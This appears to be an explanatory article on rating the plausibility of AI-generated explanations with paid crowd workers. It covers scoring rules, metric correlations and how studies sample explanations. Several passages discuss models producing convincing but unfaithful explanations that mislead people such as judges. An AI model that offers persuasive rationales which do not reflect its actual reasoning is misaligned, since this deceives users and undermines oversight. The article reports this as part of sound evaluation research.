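# Rating the plausibility of model-generated explanations with paid crowd annotators

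## What plausibility is and why people are asked to judge it

In research on language models, the plausibility of an explanation is how convincing people find it as a justification of an answer. Researchers usually measure it by paying online workers, called raters, to read a question, its answer and an explanation, and to judge whether the explanation justifies the answer. The explanation may come from a model or a person, and studies often collect ratings of both to compare them.

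One multiple-choice question about everyday life asks what the result of applying for a job is. The options are anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, less sleep, and being employed, which is the correct answer. One paid worker explained this answer with the words "being employed applying for job". Another wrote that an application leads to an interview and the interview to employment, and that the other options may not follow. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed" and added that this is a positive outcome. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) showed raters GPT-3's explanation next to each worker's. Three out of three raters preferred it to the first worker's fragment, and two out of three preferred it to the second worker's explanation.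 The second result is a little odd, since GPT-3 mostly restated the question and its answer, while the worker supplied the missing step, the interview. A plausibility rating records preferences like these regardless of the raters' reasons.

### Explanations, plausibility and faithfulness

An instance is a question, its answer, and one or more explanations to judge. The gold answer and gold explanation are the answer and the human-written explanation that come with a dataset. "Gold" means only that they serve as the reference. For example, "Being employed applying for job" is a gold explanation.

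Free-text explanations, or rationales, are one or more sentences, written by a model or a person, that explain why an input has a given answer. The older alternative was to highlight the words in the input that mattered most. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives an example where highlighting falls short. One sentence describes a child laughing in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and a second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The first leaves open whether the second is true. Highlighting words cannot convey the reason, but a crowd worker's explanation could: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

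In self-rationalization, a single model produces both the answer and the explanation. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a trick question that asks which linguist invented the lightbulb. A good self-rationalizing model would answer "none" and explain that Thomas Edison invented it and was not a linguist. In a pipeline, one model writes the explanation and a second model picks the answer from that explanation without seeing the question. The pipeline's answer therefore has to be based on the explanation, which self-rationalization doesn't guarantee. Narang and colleagues, who trained a self-rationalizing model in 2020, acknowledged that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation", in a passage that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith quote.

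*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a text generator that researchers train on human explanations and attach to an existing model. The generator learns to write explanations like those people write, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did.

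Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the program actually used that reason. They think a convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it. Raters do not see the model's reasoning either, so their ratings cannot establish faithfulness.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had drawn a similar distinction. She called explanations descriptive when they match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, and persuasive when they give up some of that match to suit the user. She worried about a field relying on human evaluation because people trust explanations that fit what they already expect. If researchers score their methods by users' reactions, publish the ones that score best and build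 on those, explanations will drift toward human expectations without anyone intending it. Herman argued this without running an experiment, but the drift would require little more than ordinary publication habits.

Marasović and colleagues use a definition of plausibility as "subjective satisfaction" with how an explanation justifies an answer. Raters are therefore reporting their own reactions, which differ, and no rating is the correct one. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), which uses the term "persuasibility", cautions that human annotation works poorly for complicated tasks because different groups of users may not agree.

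### Why text-similarity scores were not enough

Ratings are expensive and slow to collect. A program can compare a model's explanation with the gold explanation for almost nothing, and researchers tried that first. They usually used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) found early, in *e-SNLI*, that BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts, shows little about whether an explanation is correct. They started from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and paid crowd workers to explain the gold labels. Each test pair had three human explanations, and scoring one against the other two gave a BLEU of 22.51. Their first model scored almost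 the same, at 22.40. They then read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs. Among the 80 pairs that the model had labelled correctly, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct, counting partial credit. A later design that wrote the explanation before choosing the label reached a BLEU of 27.58, with 64.27% of its explanations correct. BLEU ranked their three designs in the right order, though three designs are little evidence. A high BLEU score doesn't show that a model's explanations are mostly right, since this later design scored well above the human figure and still got about a third of its explanations wrong.

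One answer can have many good explanations. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" One person might say yes because she has a big smile, and another because her team just scored a goal. Both explanations are right, but they share almost no words.

Kayser and colleagues also measured how poorly such scores match human ratings. For each of four models that answer questions about images and explain their answers, they drew 300 correctly answered instances from each of three datasets. Three raters judged each explanation. In 34 cases all three raters got the question wrong themselves, which left 3,566 explanations with a human score. The researchers then computed ten automatic scores for each explanation and compared them with the human score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the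 items in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

BERTScore was the best of the ten scores overall. It compares words by their representations inside a language model, so a synonym can count as a near match. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.293. The square of that is about 0.09, so BERTScore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how people ranked the explanations. The table gives four of the ten scores. METEOR is another word-matching score from machine translation, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human judgements of text quality.

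| Score | All three datasets | VQA-X (short questions about photographs) | e-SNLI-VE (does a sentence fit a photograph?) | VCR (film scenes that call for common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

Some of the shortfall is probably due to noise in the human ratings, since an average of three subjective judgments cannot correlate perfectly with any metric. But noise alone seems unlikely to explain why BLEU-4's correlation falls from 0.373 to 0.038. Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations in VCR are more complex or more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. If they are right, similarity scores are least reliable on the questions that need the most explaining.

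Marasović and colleagues used BERTScore anyway, as an inexpensive guide during model development, and kept raters for the final versions. Their results allow a second check on BERTScore. They counted it as zero wherever a model answered wrongly, so dividing a model's average BERTScore by its accuracy gives roughly its average on the questions it got right. On the e-SNLI data, this average is about 90.0 out of 100 for their smallest model and 90.5 for one fourteen times as large. Raters saw a much larger improvement, from 16.7 to 41.6 out of 100.

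Another automatic method ignores wording and measures simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps a person or a second model predict the model's output. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith used a variant in which the second model predicts the gold answer, and they subtracted its accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. Human explanations in e-SNLI raised accuracy by 7.77 percentage points, while those of a self-rationalizing model lowered it by 0.86. This measure is useful, but it concerns help with a prediction, and a reader may find an explanation convincing even if it gives no such help.

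### How crowd work is organised

Researchers asked people to judge plausibility itself, and the three 2021 rating studies described below all recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk. This marketplace for small online tasks launched in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* by Kauffman (2026), a former worker. It closed on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

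A requester, in this case a research team, posted a "human intelligence task" (HIT), a self-contained job that paid a fixed sum. For Marasović and colleagues, one HIT was a set of ten instances to rate. Researchers often released HITs in batches, such as all those for one model on one dataset. A worker accepted the HIT, finished it within the allotted time and submitted it. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, the requester then had 30 days to reject the work or approve it, which released the payment.

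A worker's approval rate was the percentage of their submitted work that requesters had approved. By default, any active worker could take any HIT, but requesters could restrict who was eligible by setting qualifications. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* lists a minimum approval rate, a minimum number of approved HITs, a country, and qualifications that requesters created themselves, such as passing a test. Amazon kept the approval rate at 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments, so it was a poor way to screen newcomers. Requesters who wanted experienced workers also had to require a minimum number of approved HITs.

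### Three rating studies and their datasets

Kayser and colleagues built the e-ViL benchmark to compare models that explain their answers about images. Earlier papers had asked raters different questions and computed scores differently, so nobody could compare their models. In e-ViL, more than 200 raters answered the same question, whether the explanation justifies the answer, and their replies were all scored the same way. The best of the four models averaged 68.5 out of 100, and the gold explanations averaged 79.3.

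Marasović and colleagues reused much of this procedure for text-only tasks. Self-rationalizing models had needed large collections of human explanations for training, and the team wanted to know how well a model could do with 48 examples. They combined four existing datasets into the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB). Across the four, GPT-3's explanations had an average plausibility score of about 51 out of 100, compared with about 76 for human explanations.

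Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether GPT-3 could replace crowd workers in writing explanations. They gave it the gold answer and a few worked examples, so it only had to write the explanation. Raters compared its explanations with the gold ones, and in a second study they judged single explanations on seven criteria, the last of which was acceptability, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the explanation is good enough overall. The team then used judgments like these to train a filter that selects GPT-3's better explanations.

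On the dataset with the "being employed" fragment, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation in 44.8% of comparisons and the worker's in 20.3%, and the rest were ties. When the researchers replaced the crowd-written examples in GPT-3's prompt with careful ones of their own, the figures became 78.9% and 7.2%. Yet all three raters found GPT-3's explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of these questions. Evidently, it is much easier to write an explanation that raters prefer to a worker's weak one than to write one that all three raters accept. Raters also disagreed a good deal. In the paired comparisons, their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was between 0.2 and 0.5.

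The gold explanations in these studies vary a great deal, mainly because their makers collected them differently. For e-SNLI, workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then had to use at least half of them in a sentence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that covers the same dataset, reports that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each. An earlier dataset, SNLI-VE, replaced the first sentence of each SNLI pair with the photograph it describes. To make e-SNLI-VE, Kayser and colleagues merged the SNLI-VE pairs with the e-SNLI explanations, then filtered the result and corrected some of its labels.

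The job question comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge for which two sets of explanations exist. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the first set, CoS-E, from one worker per question. Their software rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or merely copied the question or an option. "Being employed applying for job" has five words and passes both checks. Marasović and colleagues left CoS-E out of their benchmark, FEB, because they considered it too noisy, and used the second set, ECQA, instead. ECQA's creators wanted to remedy these faults, so they had workers explain why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. FEB keeps only the part about the right option.

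The task in ComVE is to identify which of two similar statements makes no sense, for example that John put a turkey into a fridge or that he put an elephant into one, and to explain why. Wang, Liang and colleagues, who introduced it in *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020), already distrusted BLEU, so they also had three crowd workers score a sample of the generated reasons from 0 to 3. The last dataset, SBIC, comes from *Social Bias Frames* (2019) and consists of online posts with notes on whether a post is offensive, which group it targets and what it implies about that group. The notes are not sentences, so Marasović and colleagues wrote rules to turn them into explanations such as "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive". Every inoffensive post received the same fixed sentence, so half of this task is very easy to explain.

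The models in all three studies are long out of date, so scores such as 51 and 68.5 are now of historical interest. GPT-3 was by far the largest. The best model in e-ViL generated its explanations with a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the largest model Marasović and colleagues trained themselves had 2.8 billion parameters.

Researchers are still studying how people respond to a model's explanations. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) list explanations that a model writes on request among the main ways to explain a single output, and they examine how explanations affect users' trust in healthcare and autonomous driving. They also note that a model trained to predict the next word learns to produce plausible text. We should therefore generally expect its explanations to be convincing, whether or not they match the model's computation.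 Some researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that rates explanations in place of a person, hoping for cheaper and more consistent ratings.

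## The question raters answer and how answers become a score

Two studies asked raters about the human explanations in VCR, the dataset of film scenes, and offered the same four answers: yes, weak yes, weak no and no. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) reported a plausibility of 87.2 out of 100 in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, while Kayser and colleagues reported 77.3 in *e-ViL*. The scores differ by ten points because the first team counted a weak yes as a full yes, while the second gave it two thirds of a point. The raters in *e-ViL* were no stricter, since 87.9% of their answers were yes or weak yes, almost the same as the earlier study's 87.2.

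A plausibility score is therefore hard to read without knowing what the raters were asked and how the researchers combined their answers.

### A question with four answers

In the 2020 study, workers judged whether an explanation supports a given answer in the context of an image. Earlier studies had asked for a plain yes or no. Marasović and colleagues added "weak yes" and "weak no" to help with cases that fall slightly short of a clear-cut judgment, then counted them as yes and no when scoring. An explanation's score was the share of its three raters who answered yes or weak yes, and a model's score was the average of its explanations' scores.

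The same workers first judged each explanation without the image. Explanations from a language model that had no access to the images scored 70.6 on VCR before the raters saw the image and 53.1 after. Human explanations fell only slightly, from 90.7 to 87.2. The question was nearly the same both times, but the second time raters could check the explanation against the image.

Kayser and colleagues asked raters, "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" For FEB, the text-only benchmark, Marasović and colleagues shortened the question to "Does the explanation justify the answer?" Both teams scored yes as 1, weak yes as 2/3, weak no as 1/3 and no as 0, and averaged the scores of three raters.

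Both image studies told raters that merely repeating the answer does not justify it. *e-ViL* also advised raters to think of their own explanation before reading the ones on the screen. Raters then ticked any shortcomings in a second question: the explanation might justify the answer insufficiently, describe the image wrongly or make no sense. The form did not let them answer yes and also tick a shortcoming, or answer no or weak no without ticking one. A yes thus meant that the rater had found no fault, and raters with a minor objection had to answer weak yes instead. This may partly explain why weak yes made up 25% to 37% of the ratings of human explanations.

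The shortcomings add information that the score lacks. The best model in e-ViL, the team's own e-UG, averaged 68.5, and an older one, PJ-X, averaged 59.2. Raters found insufficient justification in similar shares of their explanations, 25.0% for e-UG and 26.4% for PJ-X. But they judged only 15.9% of e-UG's explanations untrue to the image, compared with 25.0% of PJ-X's. Most of the difference between the two models is probably in how accurately they recognized what was in the image.

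*On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning* (Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2022) used the four options to rate models' answers as well as their explanations, asking five raters "Given the image and the question, is this answer likely?" VCR required this because its answers are full sentences. A model that received no image information scored 54.5 on an automatic substitute for accuracy, which matches the model's sentence to the answer option with the most words in common, but only 29.4 from raters. A score of 0.67 on this question means that an answer is fairly likely, not that an explanation justifies it fairly well.

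### Yes-or-no questions and the threshold for passing

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, asked a simpler question because many of their raters were not language experts. They showed raters the input, the model's label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supports the label. Five people rated each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation counted as correct if most of the five called it good. On e-SNLI, 90% of the explanations from their largest model counted as correct, compared with 78% of the human-written ones. On the noisy CoS-E, the figures were 30% and 16%.

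A majority vote pushes scores towards the extremes. Suppose each of five raters independently says yes with probability *p*. The chance that at least three say yes is 10*p*³ − 15*p*⁴ + 6*p*⁵. If every explanation in a set convinces 80% of readers, about 94% of the set passes, and if every explanation convinces 40%, about 32% passes. Averaging the individual votes would have given 80% and 40%. Real explanations vary in how many readers they convince, so the formula can't convert one published score into another, but it shows why 90% under a majority rule is a weaker result than an average of 90% yes votes.

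For the acceptability judgments described earlier, Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters a question, its answer and five explanations from GPT-3, and asked them to tick each one that adequately explained the answer. Three people judged each explanation. The researchers usually counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three had ticked it, reasoning that a system with many users should show them explanations that are unambiguously acceptable. They also reported results for a looser threshold of two out of three.

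One of the five explanations came from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word. The other four came from sampling, which picks each word partly at random. The table gives the percentage that passes each threshold. Its last two rows count questions for which at least one of the five explanations passes.

| GPT-3's explanations | All three raters | At least two raters |
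|---|---|---|
| Greedy, CommonsenseQA | 46.3 | 77.9 |
| Greedy, SNLI | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| Sampled, CommonsenseQA | 25.1 | 50.5 |
| Sampled, SNLI | 11.3 | 23.5 |
| At least one of five, CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 97.7 |
| At least one of five, SNLI | 51.2 | 79.5 |

A researcher could use the same votes to report that GPT-3 explains fewer than half of the CommonsenseQA questions acceptably, or more than three quarters of them, depending on how many of the three raters must agree. The threshold also changes the gap between the two tasks for greedy explanations, which is about 15 points when all three raters must agree and about 27 when two are enough.

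Unanimity becomes harder as the number of raters grows. An explanation that convinces 80% of readers has a 51% chance of convincing all three of three independent raters and a 33% chance of convincing all five of five. Two studies that require unanimous approval are therefore comparable only if they used the same number of raters.

"Acceptable" was a lenient standard in another way, because raters were instructed to accept an explanation if part of it was acceptable and sufficient, even if the rest was nonsensical or rambling. In e-ViL, raters could not have given such an explanation a plain yes, since they would have had to tick a shortcoming.

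### One set of ratings under several rules

Suppose three raters give an explanation weak yes, weak yes and no. Its mean score is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44, which looks like a failure. Its median, the middle rating in order, is weak yes. Merging weak yes with yes and weak no with no gives two yes ratings out of three, so the explanation passes a majority rule but fails a unanimity rule. The table compares it with a second explanation, whose ratings are yes, weak no and weak no.

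| Rule | Weak yes, weak yes, no | Yes, weak no, weak no |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with steps of one third | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Median | Weak yes | Weak no |
| Share of yes after merging | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Majority after merging | Passes | Fails |
| Unanimity after merging | Fails | Fails |

The second explanation is better by the mean but worse by the next three rules. One enthusiastic rater can raise the mean, while the median and the majority don't reflect how strongly anyone feels. I would not call either treatment wrong. Researchers have reason to prefer the majority if they want an explanation that most readers will accept, and the mean if they want to use all the information in the ratings.

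The mean, however, assumes equal steps between neighbouring answers, which are scored 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Raters may not see the steps as equal. Moving from weak no to weak yes changes a rejection into an approval, which could be a bigger step than moving from weak yes to yes. The ratings of human explanations in *e-ViL*, where twelve people rated each of 300 explanations per dataset, show that this assumption can matter. The first four columns below give the percentage of ratings for each answer, and the last gives the resulting mean out of 100.

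| Dataset | No | Weak no | Weak yes | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 4.1 | 4.5 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 84.5 |
| VCR | 6.9 | 5.2 | 36.6 | 51.3 | 77.4 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 10.3 | 6.9 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 75.9 |

VQA-X ranks first under any sensible scoring, but the order of VCR and e-SNLI-VE depends on how much a weak yes is worth. VCR leads by about five points if a weak yes counts as a yes, and by about one and a half if no, weak no, weak yes and yes score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If only a plain yes counts, e-SNLI-VE leads by almost four points. With a weak no fixed at 1/3, VCR leads only when a weak yes is worth more than about 0.49.

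Kayser and colleagues tried two alternatives that do not assume the answers are equally spaced. The first was to take the median of each explanation's ratings, rounding down if it fell between two answers. The second was to fit an ordinal model, a statistical model that uses only the order of the answers and estimates the cutoffs between adjacent answers from the data. Their own model, e-UG, still beat each of the other three.

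The other alternative was a comparative score. Each rater judged the gold explanation and the generated one for the same question, without knowing which was which. A generated explanation earned 1 from a rater who rated it at least as high as the gold one and 0 otherwise, and the researchers took the median. Suppose the raters who gave weak yes, weak yes and no had given the gold explanation yes, weak yes and no. The first preferred the gold explanation and the other two rated them equally, so the generated explanation scores 1. This method cancels out differences in strictness between raters. But a bad explanation can earn 1 by matching a bad gold explanation, so the score is a poor measure of absolute quality. e-UG came first again. It had led the runner-up by 5.7 points on the ordinary mean, so assuming equal steps between answers did not change which model came first, but it could in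 a closer contest.

A model's overall score is then averaged over its explanations, which can hide large differences between kinds of examples. GPT-3's explanations on SBIC, the collection of possibly offensive posts, averaged 72.7 in FEB. The average was 92.7 for inoffensive posts, which all have the same fixed explanation, and 52.6 for offensive ones. Marasović and colleagues therefore treated the score on offensive posts as the main one.

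Kayser and colleagues also multiplied each model's explanation score by its task score, so explanations for wrong answers added nothing to the combined score. On VQA-X, the model from the 2020 study had slightly more plausible explanations than PJ-X (67.1 against 65.4), but PJ-X answered more questions correctly and had the higher combined score (49.9 against 46.0). The combined score is useful for choosing a whole system, but it no longer measures plausibility alone.

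### Asking about seven attributes

A researcher cannot tell from one overall rating whether an explanation is false, badly written or uninformative. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore used six questions to measure seven attributes, and collected the overall acceptability judgment in a separate run.

In the first part, raters saw only the explanation, without the question it was meant to answer. They rated it generally false, sometimes or partially true, or generally true, or said they needed more information to tell. Any of the three truth ratings counted as a sign of generality, meaning that the statement can be assessed on its own, and the rating itself measured factuality. Raters then said whether the statement was grammatical. They could not change these answers after seeing the context.

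The second part revealed the question and the answer. Raters said whether the explanation gave any new facts, information or reasoning. If they said yes, they judged whether the new information was relevant to justifying the answer and, if it was, whether there was not enough, enough or too much of it. The researchers had noticed that some explanations just turn the question and answer into a statement, which can be true but useless. Earlier questionnaires had tended to combine novelty, relevance and sufficiency in a single rating of informativeness.

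The table gives the average for each attribute on a scale from −1 to 1. For the amount of information, 0 is best, negative values mean too little information, and positive values mean too much.

| Attribute | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3, SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
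| New information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supports the answer | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

For a yes-or-no attribute, an average of 0 means that half of the votes were yes, and 0.5 means that three quarters were. GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA thus received about 75% yes votes for acceptability, but only about 55% for containing anything new. Some raters must have accepted explanations that they or others considered restatements. Under e-ViL's instructions, a restatement would not have counted as valid.

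The follow-up questions save raters' time, but they change what the averages describe. Only 78 of the 250 CoS-E explanations received any rating for the amount of information, so the −0.5 in the table covers only the better explanations in that dataset. Scores for support for the answer are not comparable between the two tasks, because the researchers changed the form for SNLI so that every rater answered this question, while for CommonsenseQA only raters who had found new information did. Part of the gap between GPT-3's 0.5 and −0.1 may come from that change in the form.

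Wiegreffe and colleagues tried three or four versions of the questions and layout to find the one on which raters agreed most. This is sensible, although raters can agree closely on a question that doesn't measure what the researcher wants to know. The team deliberately let raters decide what "relevant" meant, citing the view in psychology that an explanation is good to the extent that people find it satisfying.

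### Choosing between two explanations

In the head-to-head format, raters saw a question, its answer and two explanations, and chose the one that better explained the answer. They could also call the two equally good or equally bad. If the explanations were merely similar, raters were asked to pick one anyway and tick a box marking the choice as close.

One training example asked where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, with the answer "house". The weaker explanation was "A house has lanterns." The better one said that people keep furniture such as lanterns at home for personal use, which accounts for the words "not for sale". A rater might accept the weaker explanation on its own, but would easily see what it leaves out when comparing the two.

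Three raters judged each of 250 questions, and the table gives the percentage of their judgments for each outcome. The second column shows who wrote the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

| Rival explanations | Examples written by | GPT-3 preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers | 44.8 | 34.9 | 20.3 |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 78.9 | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| ECQA | Crowd workers | 34.4 | 12.9 | 52.7 |
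| ECQA | Researchers | 45.7 | 9.7 | 44.5 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers | 24.8 | 11.6 | 63.6 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 40.7 | 9.7 | 49.6 |

Better examples made raters prefer GPT-3's explanations more often in every comparison. Raters' preferences also depended on which explanations GPT-3's were compared with. In the rows with researchers' examples, the same GPT-3 explanations for CommonsenseQA were compared with those from CoS-E and ECQA, and raters preferred them to CoS-E's far more often than to ECQA's.

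With the researchers' examples, GPT-3's and ECQA's explanations were almost exactly level in the direct comparison, but their acceptability ratings were far apart, at 0.5 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for ECQA, or roughly 75% and 55% of the votes. Similarly, e-SNLI's explanations were only modestly ahead of GPT-3's in the direct comparison but far ahead on acceptability, at 0.7 to 0.0.

The disagreement over ECQA may arise because its explanations also reject the wrong options, which raters never saw. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid these options because CommonsenseQA questions often have more than one defensible answer, and they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. They also told raters to treat the given answer as correct. A rater reading that applying for a job "may not result in the other options" could not tell what those options were. The researchers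 acknowledged a possible slight bias against ECQA and suggested that this may be why raters often found too much information in its explanations. But the options were hidden in both formats, so this can explain the disagreement only if the confusing extra text counts against an explanation more when raters judge it alone.

That is quite possible, because the two formats favor different qualities. ECQA's explanations contain more new information than GPT-3's and support the answer better, and raters can easily see both advantages when they compare a thin explanation with a full one side by side. A rater who sees a single explanation only has to decide whether it is adequate. A short, grammatical sentence may be enough for that, while a long, clumsy one gives the rater more to object to.

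The two results can also both be right. Acceptability measures how often raters find an explanation good enough, while a comparison also ranks pairs in which both explanations are acceptable or both are unacceptable. Suppose that acceptable explanations always beat unacceptable ones, and that whether GPT-3's explanation is acceptable is unrelated to whether ECQA's is. With 75% and 55% acceptable, GPT-3 wins about 34% of all comparisons because only its explanation is acceptable, and ECQA wins about 14% for the same reason. Excluding ties, the other comparisons make up 43% of the total, and ECQA would need to win about 31 of those 43 percentage points to match the raters' even result. GPT-3 would then fail less often, but ECQA would usually be better when both succeed or both fail. These assumptions are surely too simple, but they show that the results do not contradict each other.

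The task layout may also have contributed. The number of HITs implies that raters judged GPT-3's greedy explanation on the same screen as its four sampled ones, while each ECQA explanation appeared alone. The sampled explanations were weaker on average, so the greedy one could have looked better beside them. Nobody tested this, but it would be easy to test by showing every explanation separately.

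Marasović and colleagues left out ECQA's refutations in FEB, where the human explanations scored 70.9 and GPT-3's scored 45.1. This fits the idea that the refutations of hidden options had lowered ECQA's earlier results, but FEB also used a different rating question, another version of GPT-3, and prompt examples from the dataset. With crowd-written examples in the prompt, ECQA had already beaten GPT-3 head to head, by 52.7% to 34.4%, even with its refutations included. To isolate the effect of the refutations, a researcher would have to show raters the same ECQA explanations with and without them and keep everything else the same.

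## Which explanations are rated and which answer raters are shown

Researchers have to choose which of a model's explanations to show raters and which answer those explanations should support. This choice alone can determine which of two models scores higher.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Model A answers only the easy ones correctly, and raters give its explanations for those an average of 80 out of 100. Model B answers every question correctly, and its explanations average 80 on the easy questions and 60 on the hard ones. If raters see only explanations of correct answers, A scores 80 and B scores 70, although B's explanations are rated as highly as A's on the questions both models answer correctly.

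*e-ViL* (Kayser et al.) and FEB (Marasović et al.) showed raters only explanations of correct predictions. Wiegreffe et al. instead gave GPT-3 the gold answer and had it explain that answer, regardless of what it would have answered on its own.

### Rating only correct predictions

Rating explanations only for correct predictions was already common practice. In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), which introduced VQA-X and the PJ-X model, Park, Hendricks and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly answered examples from each of two datasets and had three people compare each generated explanation with a human one. Kayser and colleagues also limited rating to correct predictions. They assumed, as what they called a simplified scenario, that an explanation is always false when it justifies a wrong answer, so there would be no point in paying raters to judge it.

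The rule also means that raters, model and dataset usually agree on the answer. In both benchmarks, raters first answered the question themselves. Kayser and colleagues discarded the ratings of anyone who answered wrongly, and the FEB form did not accept wrong answers. Marasović and colleagues skipped this step for ECQA because they could not teach workers to pick the most likely of several likely answers, so some ECQA raters probably judged explanations of an answer they would not have chosen.

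The assumption behind the rule is questionable if the aim is to measure plausibility, because a false explanation can still convince people. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows. It wrongly answers noon, and explains that there is a clock on the building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. An automatic measure of how well a text fits common sense gave this explanation 0.88 out of 1. Across three models and 500 questions from each of three datasets, explanations of correct answers scored on average only 0.011 higher than explanations of wrong ones. The measure ignores the image, so raters who can see the photograph should do better. But the result makes it hard to believe that explanations of wrong answers generally deserve a plausibility of zero.

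Correct predictions are also likely to be easier to explain than incorrect ones. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) studied sentences with a blank and two options for filling it. They ranked the sentences from easy to hard by how confident a separate model had been in the right option during its training. They gave GPT-3 the right option for 100 easy and 100 hard sentences and asked for a general rule that explains it. On the easy sentences, GPT-3's rules supported the answer almost as well as rules written by crowd workers. On the hard ones, raters preferred the human rules, whose win rate was 40 percentage points higher than GPT-3's.

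A correct prediction can also be luck. The smallest model in FEB labeled 67.5% of the SBIC posts correctly, and a coin toss would get half of them right. If the model labeled some posts reliably and the rest at random, it would have labeled 35% reliably and another 32.5% correctly by chance, so nearly half of its correct predictions would be luck. Real models don't divide posts so neatly into these two groups, but on a task with two labels the filter surely lets through many explanations of predictions that were correct by chance.

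### How the two benchmarks drew their samples

Kayser and colleagues shuffled each test set once. For each model, they then took the first 300 questions it had answered correctly, using each image only once and making sure every film in VCR was represented. The question order was the same for every model, so the samples overlapped as much as the selection rule allowed.

They considered using only questions that all four models had answered correctly, which would have given every model the same sample. They rejected this because the weakest model would then have determined which questions were in the benchmark, and because a future model might not answer the same questions correctly.

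The overlap can still be modest. On VCR, PJ-X answered 39.0% of the questions correctly and e-UG 69.8%, so PJ-X needed about 770 questions to reach 300 correct answers and e-UG about 430. The two samples would share about 117 questions if the models' correct answers were unrelated, and about 168 if PJ-X was right only where e-UG was also right. Either way, raters judged the two models largely on different questions, and PJ-X's were probably easier.

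A model that learns from 48 examples can turn out better or worse depending on which 48 it gets, so Marasović and colleagues made 60 random splits of each dataset into training and test questions. They took the first six correct predictions from each split, or 360 in all. For tasks with fixed labels, they also balanced the six across the labels, for example by taking two pairs each for entailment, neutral and contradiction in e-SNLI, and three offensive and three inoffensive posts in SBIC. A single split with 300 explanations would have cost a little less, but the result might have depended on one lucky choice of training examples.

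Balancing the sample by label stops the correctness filter from over-representing labels that the model predicts well. Kayser and colleagues did not balance e-SNLI-VE, and e-UG was less accurate on neutral pairs than on the others. Neutral pairs made up 26% of the test set but should have made up about 23% of e-UG's correct predictions, based on its accuracy on each label. This shift is small, but it would be much larger for a model that rarely predicts one of the labels.

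### Explaining the gold answer

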